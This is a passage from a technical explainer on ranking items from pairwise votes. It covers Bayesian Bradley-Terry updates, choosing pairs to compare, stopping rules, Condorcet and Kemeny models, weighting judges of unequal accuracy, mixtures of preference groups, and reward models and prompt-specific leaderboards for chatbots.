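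The difference between the result and the expected result is also the slope of the log-likelihood for that game. An Elo update is therefore one step uphill towards the maximum-likelihood fit, and K sets the step size. Elo doesn't track how uncertain each rating is, so a beginner's third game and a veteran's three-thousandth can move their ratings equally far unless someone sets K separately for each player. The order of the games also matters. If two players start at 1500 and each beats the other once, the one who won the second game finishes 1.7 points ahead. This extra weight on recent games is useful when players improve or decline, but not when judges are comparing a fixed set of essays.

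Glicko, which the statistician Mark Glickman published in 1999, and TrueSkill, which Microsoft researchers published in 2006, give each player a variance as well as a rating. Uncertain ratings then move further. The formulas that Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026), in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, use for comparative judgement of school work have the same form as TrueSkill's. Let m be the winner's mean lead before the vote, v the variance of that lead, and t = √(v + 8/π). The number 8/π comes from approximating the logistic curve with a normal one. With u = m/t, and β equal to the height of the standard normal curve at u divided by the area to its left, the update for two independent items is

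winner's mean: add (β/t) × winner's variance

loser's mean: subtract (β/t) × loser's variance

each variance V: subtract β(β + u)/t² × V².

When two new items, each with mean 0 and variance 1, are compared, the winner's mean rises by 0.37, the loser's falls by 0.37, and both variances shrink to 0.86. If one of these new items instead beats an established item with mean 0 and variance 0.05, the new item's mean rises by 0.42 and the established item's falls by only 0.02. Elo with a single value of K would move both scores by the same amount.

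The full update also tracks the correlations between items' scores, so a win for D over C slightly lowers the scores of A and B, as in the four-item example. This takes more memory, because 1,000 items have about 500,000 correlations.

### Choosing which pair to ask about

We learn most from a vote when the gap between the two items' scores is uncertain and the items seem evenly matched. After D's win over C, one more vote between A and D would reduce the variance of their gap by about 22 percent. One more between A and B would reduce the variance of their gap by only about 4 percent, because 45 votes already inform that estimate.

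Some rules use only the second property. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, propose Swiss InfoGain, which runs in rounds like a Swiss chess tournament and favours pairs with the largest value of P(i beats j) × P(j beats i). This value is 0.25 for A against D and 0.23 for A against B, so the rule barely distinguishes the untested pair from the tested one. Despite its name, the rule does not calculate the full information gain, which would subtract the uncertainty that would remain in a vote even if we knew the scores exactly. When we already know that two items are equal, the vote between them is unpredictable, but we learn almost nothing from it.

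Even so, the rule did well in their simulations. They gave 100 items true values from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 200 Elo points, allowed ties, and measured the correlation between true and estimated values. In the first experiment, most methods had about 550 comparisons. Swiss InfoGain beat a maximum-likelihood Bradley–Terry fit to random pairs. It also beat counting wins over all 4,950 pairs, which gave a correlation of about 0.96. The second experiment used budgets from 500 to 20,000 comparisons, with 100 repetitions. The Bradley–Terry fit needed more than 17,500 random comparisons to overtake Swiss InfoGain.

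It is less clear how many comparisons Swiss InfoGain used. The reported number is about 550 in the first experiment, a ninth of all pairs, but averages just under 2,500 in the second, half of all pairs. The larger number is more believable. With 550 comparisons, each item appears about 11 times, and a rough calculation suggests that the correlation should stay below 0.9 even if every pair is evenly matched. Reaching 0.96 would take about 50 appearances per item, or 2,500 comparisons. The claim that Swiss InfoGain is 86 percent more efficient than Bradley–Terry uses the larger number, but the claim that it needs nine times less data than comparing every pair uses the smaller one.

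The experiments also compared Swiss InfoGain with a baseline that differs both in how it chooses pairs and in how it turns votes into scores. Fitting Bradley–Terry to the pairs that Swiss InfoGain chose, with and without a prior, would have shown which difference mattered.

Jayasinghe and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by keeping the same Bayesian model and varying only the rule for choosing pairs. One rule picks the pair with the highest entropy, whose order is most uncertain. The other three use the *knowledge gradient*, which looks one vote ahead. For every possible pair, they work out the posterior after each of the two possible answers, measure how much it improves on the present one, and average the two improvements, weighted by how likely each answer is. The first of these favours the pair with the largest expected change in the ranking, the second the largest fall in uncertainty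 about ranks, and the third the largest increase in how well separated the scores are. With 20 items, running a full sampler for each answer would take 380 runs per vote, so the researchers use the quick update formulas instead.

The simulations covered 5 to 25 items, 5 to 30 comparisons per item and five noise levels, with 50 runs of every combination. The entropy rule gave the most accurate rankings at the four lower noise levels. At the highest level, the rule based on separation did better. The look-ahead rule for uncertainty about ranks came last at moderate noise, so a more elaborate calculation doesn't guarantee better questions.

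With 10 items and 100 comparisons at the highest noise level, the entropy rule put a median of 9 percent of pairs in the wrong order and the separation rule 7 percent, a difference of one pair out of 45. At the same noise level, the entropy rule was better at recovering how uncertain each item's rank was.

Choosing pairs by expected usefulness means some pairs never come up. With 15 items and 450 comparisons, the entropy rule selected only 49 percent of the possible pairs. Jayasinghe and colleagues prove that the posterior converges to the true scores and approaches a normal distribution even when earlier answers determine later questions, but their proof requires every pair to keep coming up. Choosing a random pair 20 percent of the time raised coverage to 72 percent without noticeably reducing accuracy. Random pairs can also reveal places where the Bradley–Terry model is wrong.

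They also replaced 30 percent of the answers with coin tosses at moderate noise and found that the ranking was just as accurate. They suggest that mixing in random answers could save money on human judges. But the last 30 judgements added little accuracy, so it would be simpler to stop after 70 genuine ones than to pad them out to 100 with coin tosses, which add only noise.

### Deciding when to stop

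The posterior can be used to decide when to stop collecting votes. To find a winner, one can stop when some item's chance of being best passes a threshold. On the consistent table, A has a 92 percent chance of being best, which would reach 95 percent at about 20 votes per pair if further votes fell in the same proportions. For a full ranking, one can use the chance that the whole order is right. This is a stricter test, and with many items the chance may never get high, because a few near-ties are enough to keep it low even though swapping those items would hardly matter.

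Jayasinghe and colleagues propose a measure called posterior separation reliability:

PSR = 1 − (average posterior variance of the scores) / (variance of the posterior means).

The measure is close to 1 when the items are much further apart than the uncertainty about each one, and negative when the uncertainty is larger. On the consistent table, with scores measured from their average, it is about 0.75. In the simulations it rose as the rankings became more accurate, so an organiser could use it to decide when to stop without knowing the true order. But the simulations don't establish how high it needs to be for a given purpose.

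Schools that use comparative judgement usually fix the number of comparisons in advance. A 2025 review of 101 datasets by Kinnear, Jones and Davies found that about 10 comparisons per piece of work were generally enough. Scale separation reliability, an older measure, is similar to PSR but uses a single best fit. The assessment researcher Tom Bramley warned in 2015 that choosing pairs adaptively can inflate it. Bayesian updating can allow for adaptive choices that depend only on earlier votes, because the likelihood is then the same as if the pairs had been fixed beforehand. This works only if the model and prior are about right.

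### Resorter and Fullrank

Gwern's *Resorting Media Ratings* describes Resorter, a free program for ranking a personal list. It asks questions such as whether you like one film better than another and fits a Bradley–Terry model to the answers. For every third question, it picks the item whose estimated score has the largest standard error, and for the others it picks an item at random. It then pairs that item with one of its neighbours in the current ranking, usually the one with the larger standard error. By default it asks at most about n ln n questions for a list of n items, which is 73 for a list of 23.

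In a sample run of Resorter on 23 anime series, most of the standard errors were about 18,026, on a scale where a gap of 3 means the higher-scoring series wins 95 percent of the time. Resorter had turned the user's old ratings into starting votes, and every vote between a series rated 9 and one rated 7 went the same way. The votes therefore failed Ford's condition. A normal prior on the scores would have prevented this problem. The published script requests a fit with a mild correction while it chooses questions, which should keep the estimates finite, but it produces the final ranking from an uncorrected fit.

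*Fullrank* (Niederman, 2025) presents a Bayesian alternative to Resorter and makes three criticisms of it: it relies on guesswork to choose the most informative comparison, it has no principled way to measure accuracy or decide when to stop, and it can't give the probability that a particular item is the best. The third criticism is right, but the second is too strong, because standard errors measure accuracy when they are finite.

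Fullrank uses Thurstone's normal curve instead of the logistic one. With a normal prior, this gives the posterior a known form, and a program can sample from it by adding one normal variable to another restricted to part of its range. On Niederman's laptop, each sample took a few milliseconds with up to about 100 comparisons and about 50 milliseconds with up to about 200. Choosing the next question requires no sampling, so the user doesn't have to wait.

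Fullrank only partly solves the problems it was designed to fix. Its rule for choosing pairs relies on an assumption about entropy that Niederman couldn't prove and that fails for some priors. The user is meant to stop when the posterior's entropy is low enough, but computing the entropy of the full posterior was too slow to be practical. For a few dozen items, a small change to Resorter, using a normal prior with a Laplace approximation, would give finite scores, each item's probability of being best and a sensible next question with very little computation.

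### A confident answer from the wrong model

The cyclic table gives the same posterior as the consistent one, because the likelihood is the same. The posterior probability that A is better than B is again 0.92, although A lost to B by 8 votes to 7. PSR is again 0.75. Changing the variance of the prior doesn't help, because the two tables give the same posterior under every prior.

A posterior, like the standard errors of a best fit, leaves out uncertainty about the model. One way to check the model is to simulate new votes from the posterior and compare them with the real ones. Only about 4 percent of these simulations would have A beating C by 15 to 0, and far fewer would also have B beating A and C beating B.

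Another option is to give each pair its own probability, with no scores connecting them. Gray and colleagues did this for school assessment in 2024, using a separate beta distribution for every pair. If all win rates are equally plausible beforehand, the chance that most judges would prefer A to B is 89 percent on the consistent table and 40 percent on the cyclic one. This approach can represent the cycle, but comparisons with C don't affect its estimate for A and B. Jayasinghe and colleagues found it generally less accurate than Bayesian Bradley–Terry in their simulations. However, they generated every vote from a single underlying score per item, so the simulations didn't test either method on real cycles.

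## Judges who make mistakes and judges who disagree

Bradley–Terry gives the consistent and cyclic tables the same posterior, but Condorcet's 1785 model distinguishes them. It assumes that the items have a true order and that each vote independently matches this order with probability q, which is above one half and the same for every pair.

If a ranking agrees with k of the N votes, those votes have probability q^k × (1 − q)^(N − k) when that ranking is the true one. If all rankings are equally plausible beforehand, then

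P(ranking | votes) ∝ (q / (1 − q))^k.

With q = 0.6, each extra vote that agrees with a ranking makes it 1.5 times as probable.

| Ranking | Consistent table: votes that agree | Probability | Cyclic table: votes that agree | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 32 | 79% | 29 | 25% |
| A, C, B | 27 | 10% | 30 | 37% |
| B, A, C | 27 | 10% | 30 | 37% |
| Other three orders | 13 to 18 | 0.6% in total | 15 or 16 | 0.3% in total |

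On the cyclic table, the Bradley–Terry order A, B, C is now less probable than either of the two main alternatives. The probability that A is the best item is 0.62, the total probability of the two rankings that put it first, compared with 0.89 on the consistent table.

The model's weakness is that q is the same for every pair, however far apart the items are. If q is 0.6, a vote of 15 to 0 between A and C has a probability of about 1 in 2,100. In Bradley–Terry, judges are more reliable when the gap is larger, which is more realistic for most kinds of quality.

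### The likeliest ranking and the likeliest winner

For any q above one half, the most probable ranking is the one that agrees with the most votes, which is called the Kemeny ranking. Young showed in 1988 that Condorcet had been describing this method. The Kemeny ranking is also the most probable under the Mallows model, in which each judge supplies a complete ranking whose probability falls by a constant factor with every pair it gets wrong.

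The item at the top of the most probable ranking is not always the item most likely to be best. If one judge in the cyclic table switches from C to B, B beats both A and C by 8 to 7, so it is the Condorcet winner and the Kemeny ranking is B, A, C. With q = 0.6, the possible rankings are B, A, C (47 percent), A, B, C (32 percent) and A, C, B (21 percent). A is therefore the best item with probability 53 percent, against 47 percent for B. These votes could come from eight judges who rank B, A, C and seven who rank A, C, B, in which case most judges put A second even though it is the item most likely to be best.

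This depends on q. If q is above about 0.62, B becomes the more likely best item. The value of q that best fits these votes is 31/45, or about 0.69, which gives B a 60 percent chance of being best. Picking a winner with the model therefore requires estimating q or averaging over its possible values, but finding the most probable ranking does not.

When q is barely above one half and every pair has the same number of votes, the item most likely to be best is the one with the most total wins. A ranking that agrees with k votes has a weight of approximately 1 + k ln(q / (1 − q)), so an item's chance of being best depends on how many votes agree, on average, with the rankings that put it first. Those rankings all agree with every vote the item won, and on average they agree with half of the votes between other items. Since every pair has the same number of votes, that half is the same for every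 item, and only the number of wins differs. Young also found this link with the Borda count, and *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives* (2012) extends it to choosing several items at once and to a more general model of errors.

### What to report

Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2014), in *A Statistical Decision-Theoretic Framework for Social Choice*, use a loss function to choose between these answers. It states how bad each possible report would be if a given order were true. The best report has the lowest average loss over the posterior. With q = 0.6, three reasonable loss functions lead to three different reports on the cyclic table.

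| What counts as a mistake | Best report |
|---|---|
| Any error in the ranking, however small | A, C, B or B, A, C, each with a 37% chance of being right |
| Picking an item that isn't the best | A, with a 62% chance of being right |
| Each pair in the wrong order | A, B, C, with 0.76 wrong pairs on average, against 1.00 for either rival |

The Bradley–Terry order, A, B, C, does best on the last criterion, the number of pairs in the wrong order, although it is less likely than its rivals to be exactly right. If either A, C, B or B, A, C is true, the other has two pairs in the wrong order, while A, B, C has only one. For a long list, where nobody expects every position to be right, counting wrong pairs is usually the more sensible measure.

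Azari Soufiani and colleagues prove that choosing the item most likely to be best, used as a voting rule, satisfies anonymity and neutrality, and that moving a winner up someone's ballot never makes it lose. But the rule can fail to choose a Condorcet winner, or even an item that more than half the voters rank first, as it does with B above. The winner is also hard to compute, because ten items have 3.6 million possible orders and twenty have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸.

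Computation becomes easy if the true relation between the items may itself contain cycles. Each pair can then be treated separately, and the probability that an item is best is the product of its probabilities of being truly better than each rival. For each rival, this probability is

1 / (1 + ((1 − q)/q)^m),

where m is the item's margin over that rival in votes. On the cyclic table, A is best with probability 0.40 and B with probability 0.24. There is a 36 percent chance that no item is best because the truth is a cycle. Azari Soufiani and colleagues suggest this version for cases where the truth or the voters' preferences may really be cyclic. It makes less sense for essays that differ in a single quality.

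The assumed pattern of errors matters as much as the loss. In *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (2012, first presented in 2005), Conitzer and Sandholm ask whether any pattern of independent errors would make each familiar voting rule a maximum-likelihood estimate. Such a pattern exists for the Borda count. With three items, each voter ranks the true best item first with probability 4/7, second with probability 2/7 and last with probability 1/7. The probability doubles with each Borda point, so when the probabilities are multiplied across voters, the item with the most points has the highest likelihood of being the best.

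For some rules, no pattern of errors would make the rule's choice always the most probable outcome. If an outcome is the most probable one given one batch of votes, and also given a second batch, it must be the most probable one given both. This excludes any rule that can choose the same winner from two batches but a different one from the combined votes. The single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the item with the fewest first choices, is excluded as a way of estimating a winner, but it is a valid estimate of a ranking under one rather contrived pattern of errors. So judges' mistakes alone aren't a reason to prefer Kemeny to Borda.

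### Judges of unequal accuracy

If judges differ in accuracy, a vote from a judge who is right with probability q multiplies the odds in favour of that judge's answer by q / (1 − q). On a logarithmic scale, each judge has a weight of

ln(q / (1 − q)).

A judge who is right 90 percent of the time has a weight of ln 9, or 2.20. One who is right 55 percent of the time has a weight of 0.20, so ten such judges have a combined weight of 2.01, slightly less than that of the one good judge. If the good judge prefers A and all ten others prefer B, A is still more likely to be better, but the probability is only 55 percent. A judge who guesses has a weight of zero, and one who is usually wrong has a negative weight. *Frustratingly Easy Truth Discovery* (2019) applies these weights to the Kemeny rule, which then gives the most probable ranking when judges differ in accuracy.

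We usually don't know the judges' accuracies in advance, but we can estimate them from how often the judges agree. Let e = 2q − 1, where q is a judge's accuracy, so that e is 0 for a judge who guesses and 1 for a perfect one. If two judges make independent errors and every question has a right answer, they agree with probability (1 + e₁e₂)/2. Suppose the first judge agrees with each of two others 66 percent of the time, and those two agree with each other 58 percent of the time. Then e₁e₂ and e₁e₃ are both 0.32, and e₂e₃ is 0.16. This gives e₁ = √(0.32 × 0.32 / 0.16) = 0.8, so the first judge is right 90 percent of the time and the other two are each right 70 percent of the time.

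The calculation didn't require an answer key, but it assumes that judges agree only because both tend to be right. If the second and third judges shared a bias, they would agree more often, and the formula would produce higher accuracy estimates for them.

### Fitting accuracy and scores together

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, built this idea into Bradley–Terry for work done by paid strangers online. Their method, Crowd-BT, gives each judge k an accuracy ηₖ, the probability of reporting the true preference. If p is the ordinary Bradley–Terry probability that i beats j, then

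P(judge k picks i over j) = ηₖ p + (1 − ηₖ)(1 − p).

A judge with η = 1 follows Bradley–Terry. With η = 0.5, the probability of each vote is always one half, so that judge's votes have no effect on the scores. With η = 0, every vote counts as a vote for the other item, which is useful if someone has misread the instructions and keeps choosing the worse document. The program alternates between fitting the scores with the accuracies fixed and fitting the accuracies with the scores fixed.

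Reversing the sign of every score and replacing each η by 1 − η leaves the likelihood unchanged, so we can't tell from the votes alone whether a ranking or its exact opposite is right. Chen and colleagues therefore start every judge at η = 1, assuming that most judges are good. If that is doubtful, they suggest starting from each judge's record on a few questions that experts have answered.

Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, propose a Bayesian alternative called BBQ. Judge r makes an informed choice with probability qᵣ and otherwise tosses a coin:

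P(judge r picks i over j) = qᵣ p + (1 − qᵣ)/2.

This is the Crowd-BT formula with η = (1 + qᵣ)/2, so η can't fall below one half. BBQ can therefore ignore a judge's votes but never reverse them. It puts a gamma prior on the strengths and a beta prior on the judges' qualities.

In each round of fitting, the program calculates the probability that each vote was an informed choice. If a judge with q = 0.8 picks an item with an 80 percent chance of winning, that probability is 0.8 × 0.8 / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.86. If the judge picks an item with a 20 percent chance, it is 0.62. Apart from a correction for the prior, the judge's new q is the average of these probabilities over all their votes. The items' new strengths come from a version of Zermelo's update that weights each vote by its probability of being informed. No round can make the fit worse, but the program may settle on a solution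 that isn't the best overall.

Aczel and colleagues compared BBQ with Crowd-BT and with a Bayesian Bradley–Terry model that treats all judges alike. They repeatedly resampled each dataset at random and counted how often each method chose the same best item as it had on the full data.

| Data | All judges alike | Crowd-BT | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed images, all judges | 75% | 85% | 99% |
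| Compressed images, screened judges only | 98.9% | 98.6% | 99.8% |
| Compressed images, unscreened judges only | 24% | 33% | 62% |
| HUMAINE (language models) | 97.3% | 85.6% | 97.5% |
| MT-Bench (language models) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Modelling the judges helped most when many were careless, and hardly at all when someone had already screened them. Screening alone helped about as much as modelling the judges. The rest of the ranking barely changed. On the full set of image votes, the average Kendall's tau between resampled and full rankings was 0.927 for BBQ and 0.924 for the model that treats judges alike.

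These percentages measure stability, and a stable method can still be wrong. The images included the uncompressed original, which ought to rank first, so its position provides one check on accuracy. With only unscreened judges, BBQ ranked it first and the other two methods did not.

### When a minority looks unreliable

Aczel and colleagues also found that judges who agreed more with the final ranking had higher estimated quality, with a correlation of 0.55 among 50 screened judges and 0.72 among 62 unscreened ones. They take this as a sign that the model identifies reliable judges. But the model raises a judge's estimated quality when their choices match the current scores, so some correlation is inevitable. The correlation would also appear if the low-rated judges were careful people with different tastes.

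Suppose six judges rank three proposals in the order A, B, C, four rank them B, C, A, and each judge compares every pair. B has 14 wins, A has 12 and C has 4, so ordinary Bradley–Terry puts B first. If the model also estimates each judge's quality, with no prior, BBQ's formula fits best when the six judges have a quality of 1 and the four have a quality of 0. A then comes first, and the result is the same as if the four had never voted.

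Crowd-BT is even worse for the four judges, because it counts their votes in reverse. They agree with the order A, B, C on only one pair out of three, so the model estimates their accuracy to be below one half. All ten judges prefer B to C, but the model counts these four judges' votes for B over C as evidence that C is better.

A is a defensible winner here, since it beats both rivals by 6 to 4. But a step meant to remove carelessness has settled a disagreement between two groups. The risk of this happening is small for compressed images, because closeness to the original is nearly a matter of fact. It is much greater for policy proposals, or for judgements about which chatbot reply is more helpful.

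Questions with known answers offer some protection because they test attention separately from taste, but the answers have to come from outside the vote. Chen and colleagues mention that one could use pairs on which at least 90 percent of more than ten judges agree, though a careful judge with unusual views may fail that test too. Comparing the low-rated judges with each other also helps. People who guess agree about half the time, whereas the four judges in the example always agree.

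### Disagreement that looks like noise

Suppose half of a large group ranks the items A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50:50, as it would if everyone tossed coins. A proof in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) uses the same symmetry, in which votes from people with opposite preferences can have the same distribution as votes from indifferent people. No method can distinguish these cases using only the vote totals, however many votes there are. As votes accumulate, a Bradley–Terry posterior will become more certain that the three items are equally good, even though everyone in the group prefers some to others.

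*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) adds a third explanation, that people might have answered "neither" if the form had allowed it. Error calls for more votes, a lasting difference calls for separate rankings, and an unclear question calls for a better one. The paper concludes that anonymous two-way choices can't justify any of these responses over the others.

Slightly richer data can help distinguish judges who disagree from judges who answer at random. If the same person answers a question twice, someone with a firm preference will usually repeat the answer, while someone tossing a coin will repeat it half the time. Allowing ties reveals indifference. Linking each person's answers to different questions helps show which judges share a ranking. Suppose one group ranks A above B above C, an equally large group ranks them in reverse, and each person's answers follow their group's ranking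 80 percent of the time. The win table shows 50:50 on every pair, but someone who prefers A to B, B to C and A to C is 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 times as likely to belong to the first group as to the second.

Published datasets often lack this information. *Whose Gold?* (2026), a comparison of different pools of judges, could not use two well-known datasets. In PRISM, only one person rates each conversation, and HelpSteer2 contains combined scores with no record of who gave them. MultiPref was usable because it keeps four separate judgements, two from crowdworkers and two from experts, for each of its 10,461 comparisons.

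### Finding groups in the votes

A mixture model assumes that there are several groups of judges, each with its own scores. If group h makes up a share ωₕ of the votes, Fang and colleagues write the chance that i beats j as

P(i beats j) = Σₕ ωₕ / (1 + e^−(sᵢʰ − sⱼʰ)),

where sᵢʰ is item i's score in group h. When the data record who cast each vote, a program can fit the model by alternating between two steps. It works out how likely each judge is to belong to each group, as in the 64-to-1 example, and then refits each group's scores with the votes weighted by those probabilities.

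When we don't know which judge cast which vote, a model is *identifiable* if only one set of groups could have produced the exact vote shares. With two groups and n items, the unknowns are n − 1 score differences for each group and the groups' relative size, or 2n − 1 in total. The pairs supply n(n − 1)/2 vote shares. Three items give 3 shares for 5 unknowns and four items give 6 for 7, so neither is enough. Five items give 10 shares for 9 unknowns.

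Having enough equations doesn't guarantee a unique solution, and whether there was one here stayed an open question for years. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues settled it with algebraic geometry in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022). With five or more items, the vote shares determine both groups' scores and sizes, except in a set of special cases with zero volume. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019) proves that pairwise votes alone can't determine the scores and sizes of two groups in every case. For example, if two equal-sized groups have opposite scores, every pair splits 50:50 however strong the preferences are.

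Cases close to the special ones need enormous amounts of data. Suppose 55 percent of judges have strengths of 4:2:1 for A, B and C, and the other 45 percent have strengths of 1:2:4. A gets 51.7 percent of the votes against B, B gets 51.7 percent against C, and A gets 53.0 percent against C. A single Bradley–Terry group with very weak preferences could match the first two figures, but would give A 53.3 percent against C. Detecting that difference at two standard errors would take about 270,000 votes on every pair, and even then we would know only that a single group doesn't fit. More items would help, but asking each judge three linked questions would take far less data.

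Longer rankings carry more information than pairs because all the choices in a ranking come from one person. According to *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2016), complete rankings of four or more items always identify two Plackett–Luce groups. *MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where shorter rankings are not enough. In one population, half the judges rank four answers A, B, C, D and half rank them B, A, D, C. Another population splits equally between A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D. If each judge ranks only two or three of the answers, both populations produce identical data. We can tell from these data that half the judges prefer A to B and half prefer C to D, but not whether they are the same judges.

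In a test on artificial data, Li and colleagues found that sorting judges into three or four groups from pairwise choices was no better than guessing, while longer rankings recovered the groups. When rankings are short, they use a language model to write extra answers and place these below the ones people ranked. A scoring model's scores matched that placement for over 81 percent of the extra answers. The method sorted judges much better than a mixture of Bradley–Terry models on two datasets, but it relies partly on the assumption that judges would rank these unseen answers below the others. The results of fitting a mixture also depend on how many groups the analyst chooses.

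### One set of opinions per person

Groups are only an approximation. A hierarchical model can instead give each person their own scores, as Matthew Salganik and Karen Levy did for wiki surveys, in which respondents repeatedly choose between two ideas and can add ideas for others to judge. In their model, a normal curve converts the difference between a respondent's scores for two ideas into the probability of choosing one over the other. Respondents' scores for each idea are normally distributed around that idea's average, and the averages have their own prior.

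Most respondents see only a few of the possible pairs, so their own votes provide no information about most ideas. The model fills those gaps mainly with each idea's average score across respondents, and moves a person's scores away from that average as the person votes. Salganik and Levy then report the estimated chance that a randomly chosen respondent would prefer an idea to a randomly chosen rival.

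Averaging over people prevents those who vote most from dominating. If one enthusiast picks A over B 90 times and nine other people each pick B once, A has 90 of the 99 votes. A model with separate opinions for each respondent puts B ahead, because the 90 votes reveal a lot about one person and little about the other nine. But the normal distribution describes opinions scattered around a common centre, so it fits poorly when people fall into two opposed camps, and a few votes from each person may be too little data to correct the poor fit.

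### How much each group should count

In Condorcet's model, the loss function compares a report with the true order. Azari Soufiani and colleagues consider only this case, leaving out rules that add up voters' own utilities. When several groups have different preferences, there is no single true order, so the loss function has to weight each person's disappointment.

Suppose a mixture model has perfectly identified the six judges who rank the proposals A, B, C and the four who rank them B, C, A. A majority vote picks A. Counting total wins picks B, which is everyone's first or second choice. Drawing one judge at random and following their first choice gives A a 60 percent chance and B a 40 percent chance. More votes would make the estimates of each group's size and preferences more precise, but would not show which rule to use.

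## Learning a scoring function for items nobody compared

A Bradley–Terry fit gives no score to an item that no judge has compared, or only the average score if there is a prior. To score such items, one can describe every item with numbers, called features, and fit a function that computes a score from them. The function can score any item whose features are known, including items added after the voting ended.

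### From separate scores to a function

The simplest function is a weighted sum. If item i has features xᵢ₁, xᵢ₂ and so on, its score is

sᵢ = θ₁xᵢ₁ + θ₂xᵢ₂ + …

The program now fits the weights θ instead of a score for each item, and the rest of the Bradley–Terry model stays the same. Machine-learning researchers usually describe the fitting as minimising a loss. Each vote adds

ln(1 + e^−(winner's score − loser's score)),

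and the total is the log-likelihood with its sign reversed.

Suppose essays A, B and C in the consistent table cite three, two and one sources, and the number of sources is the only feature. The best-fitting weight is ln 2, or 0.69 per source, which gives the same strengths of 4:2:1 as before. A new essay that cites four sources and has received no votes would score 0.69 more than A and have a predicted 67 percent chance of beating it. The estimates also become more precise, because all 45 votes now go into estimating one weight. The standard error of A's lead over B falls from 0.46 to 0.25.

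Both gains depend on the function being right. This one would predict that an essay citing 20 sources beats A with odds of more than 100,000 to 1. It always gives two essays with the same number of sources the same score, whatever judges think of them. It can never rank B first, because B's number of sources lies between those of the other two. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) uses a similar example to show that a weighted sum can produce only two of the six possible orders of three items on a line.

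The condition for the best fit changes too. With separate scores, every item's expected wins equal its observed wins. With a weighted sum, only the total for each feature has to match:

Σᵢ Wᵢxᵢₖ = Σᵢ (expected wins of i) × xᵢₖ.

In the example, the fit matches the total number of sources in the winning essays across all 45 votes, which is 104. One essay can win more or fewer votes than expected as long as the others make up the difference, so the proof that Bradley–Terry scores follow the Borda count no longer applies.

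The reward models used to train chatbots work on the same principle. Developers usually start with a language model, which turns text into a long list of features, and replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number. They then train it on people's choices, sometimes fitting only the new layer but often adjusting the features as well.

Halpern and colleagues point out that a reward model has to generalise to new answers, new prompts and people who didn't vote. New prompts are a particular problem because judges never compare answers to different prompts, so adding 10 to the score of every answer to one prompt would leave the loss unchanged. The same problem arises with the two schools whose essays nobody compared with each other. A scoring function puts all the essays on one scale, but only by assuming that the features matter in the same way at both schools.

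The function may also have learned the wrong thing. *Reward Auditor* (2025) tested 26 popular reward models on altered versions of their inputs and found that most had their own pattern of weaknesses. Several were vulnerable to synonym substitution, which suggests that their scores depend partly on word choice and not just meaning.

### A leaderboard for each prompt

A scoring function can also take the question as its input instead of the answer. Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, trained a language model that takes a prompt and outputs a Bradley–Terry score for each of 130 chatbots. These scores predict which chatbot would do best on the prompt before any of them has answered, whereas a reward model can score only an existing answer.

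Fitting a separate leaderboard to each type of question, the ordinary method, takes too many votes. Questions about SQL, a database language, make up 0.6 percent of the prompts on Chatbot Arena. A stable ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes, so the site would need 500,000 to 830,000 votes in total to rank chatbots on SQL alone.

Frick and colleagues trained versions with between 135 million and 7 billion parameters on up to 1.5 million Chatbot Arena votes, then tested how well each predicted 41,507 other votes on 34 chatbots. They used two baselines, one that gave every outcome the same probability and an ordinary leaderboard with one set of scores for all prompts. The leaderboard predicted the votes better than equal probabilities did, and the best prompt-specific version improved on the leaderboard by several times that margin.

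They also built routers, which send each prompt to the chatbot with the highest predicted score. In January 2025, the best router scored 1389 on Chatbot Arena, and the best single chatbot it could choose scored 1364. A 25-point lead corresponds to winning about 54 percent of direct contests. Some of that lead is probably luck, because this router was the best of four. The four shared 8,616 votes. If the votes were split evenly, each router's score would have a standard error of about 7 or 8 points, and the best of four equally good routers would score about 8 points too high on average. But all four routers beat the best single chatbot. A router also scored higher than any of the chatbots available to it on LiveBench, a test with objectively correct answers, so the gain did not come only from pleasing voters.

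To rank chatbots for a category of prompts, Frick and colleagues average the predicted win probabilities over the prompts and fit a single set of scores to the averages. With 100 to 250 prompts, the result came close to a leaderboard fitted directly to the votes in that category. The averages generally don't follow the Bradley–Terry formula, even if it holds exactly for each prompt, which may be one reason an ordinary leaderboard fits badly. Separate scores for each prompt address this problem, but they can't represent a cycle among chatbots on a single prompt.

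### How the best fit can reverse a unanimous preference

Unlike separate scores, a weighted sum of features can violate Pareto optimality even when every pair has the same number of votes. Ge and colleagues proved this for the Bradley–Terry loss and a broad family of other convex losses. The failure can occur even when the judges are perfectly consistent, compare every pair, and each rank the items by some weighted sum of the same features.

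A scoring function that reverses a unanimous preference ignores the clearest agreement that votes can show. Large groups are rarely unanimous, but unanimity is more likely when there are few judges. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) have in mind a developer who uses a few written principles as the judges. If one answer is more helpful, more honest and less harmful than another, it should get a higher score.

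Their simplest example needs only one judge and three items, here with specific numbers. X is at (1, 0), Y at (0, 0) and Z at (−0.01, 0.01). The judge gives the first feature a weight of 0.5 and the second a weight of 1, so X scores 0.5, Z scores 0.005 and Y scores 0, and the judge ranks them in that order. Suppose the squares of the fitted weights must add up to 1. The table shows the loss from each comparison for three choices of weights.

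| Weights | X over Y | X over Z | Z over Y | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge's own, scaled to length 1: (0.45, 0.89) | 0.494 | 0.496 | 0.691 | 1.681 |
| Equal weights, which tie Y and Z: (0.71, 0.71) | 0.401 | 0.401 | 0.693 | 1.495 |
| Best fit: (1.00, 0.004) | 0.313 | 0.311 | 0.698 | 1.322 |

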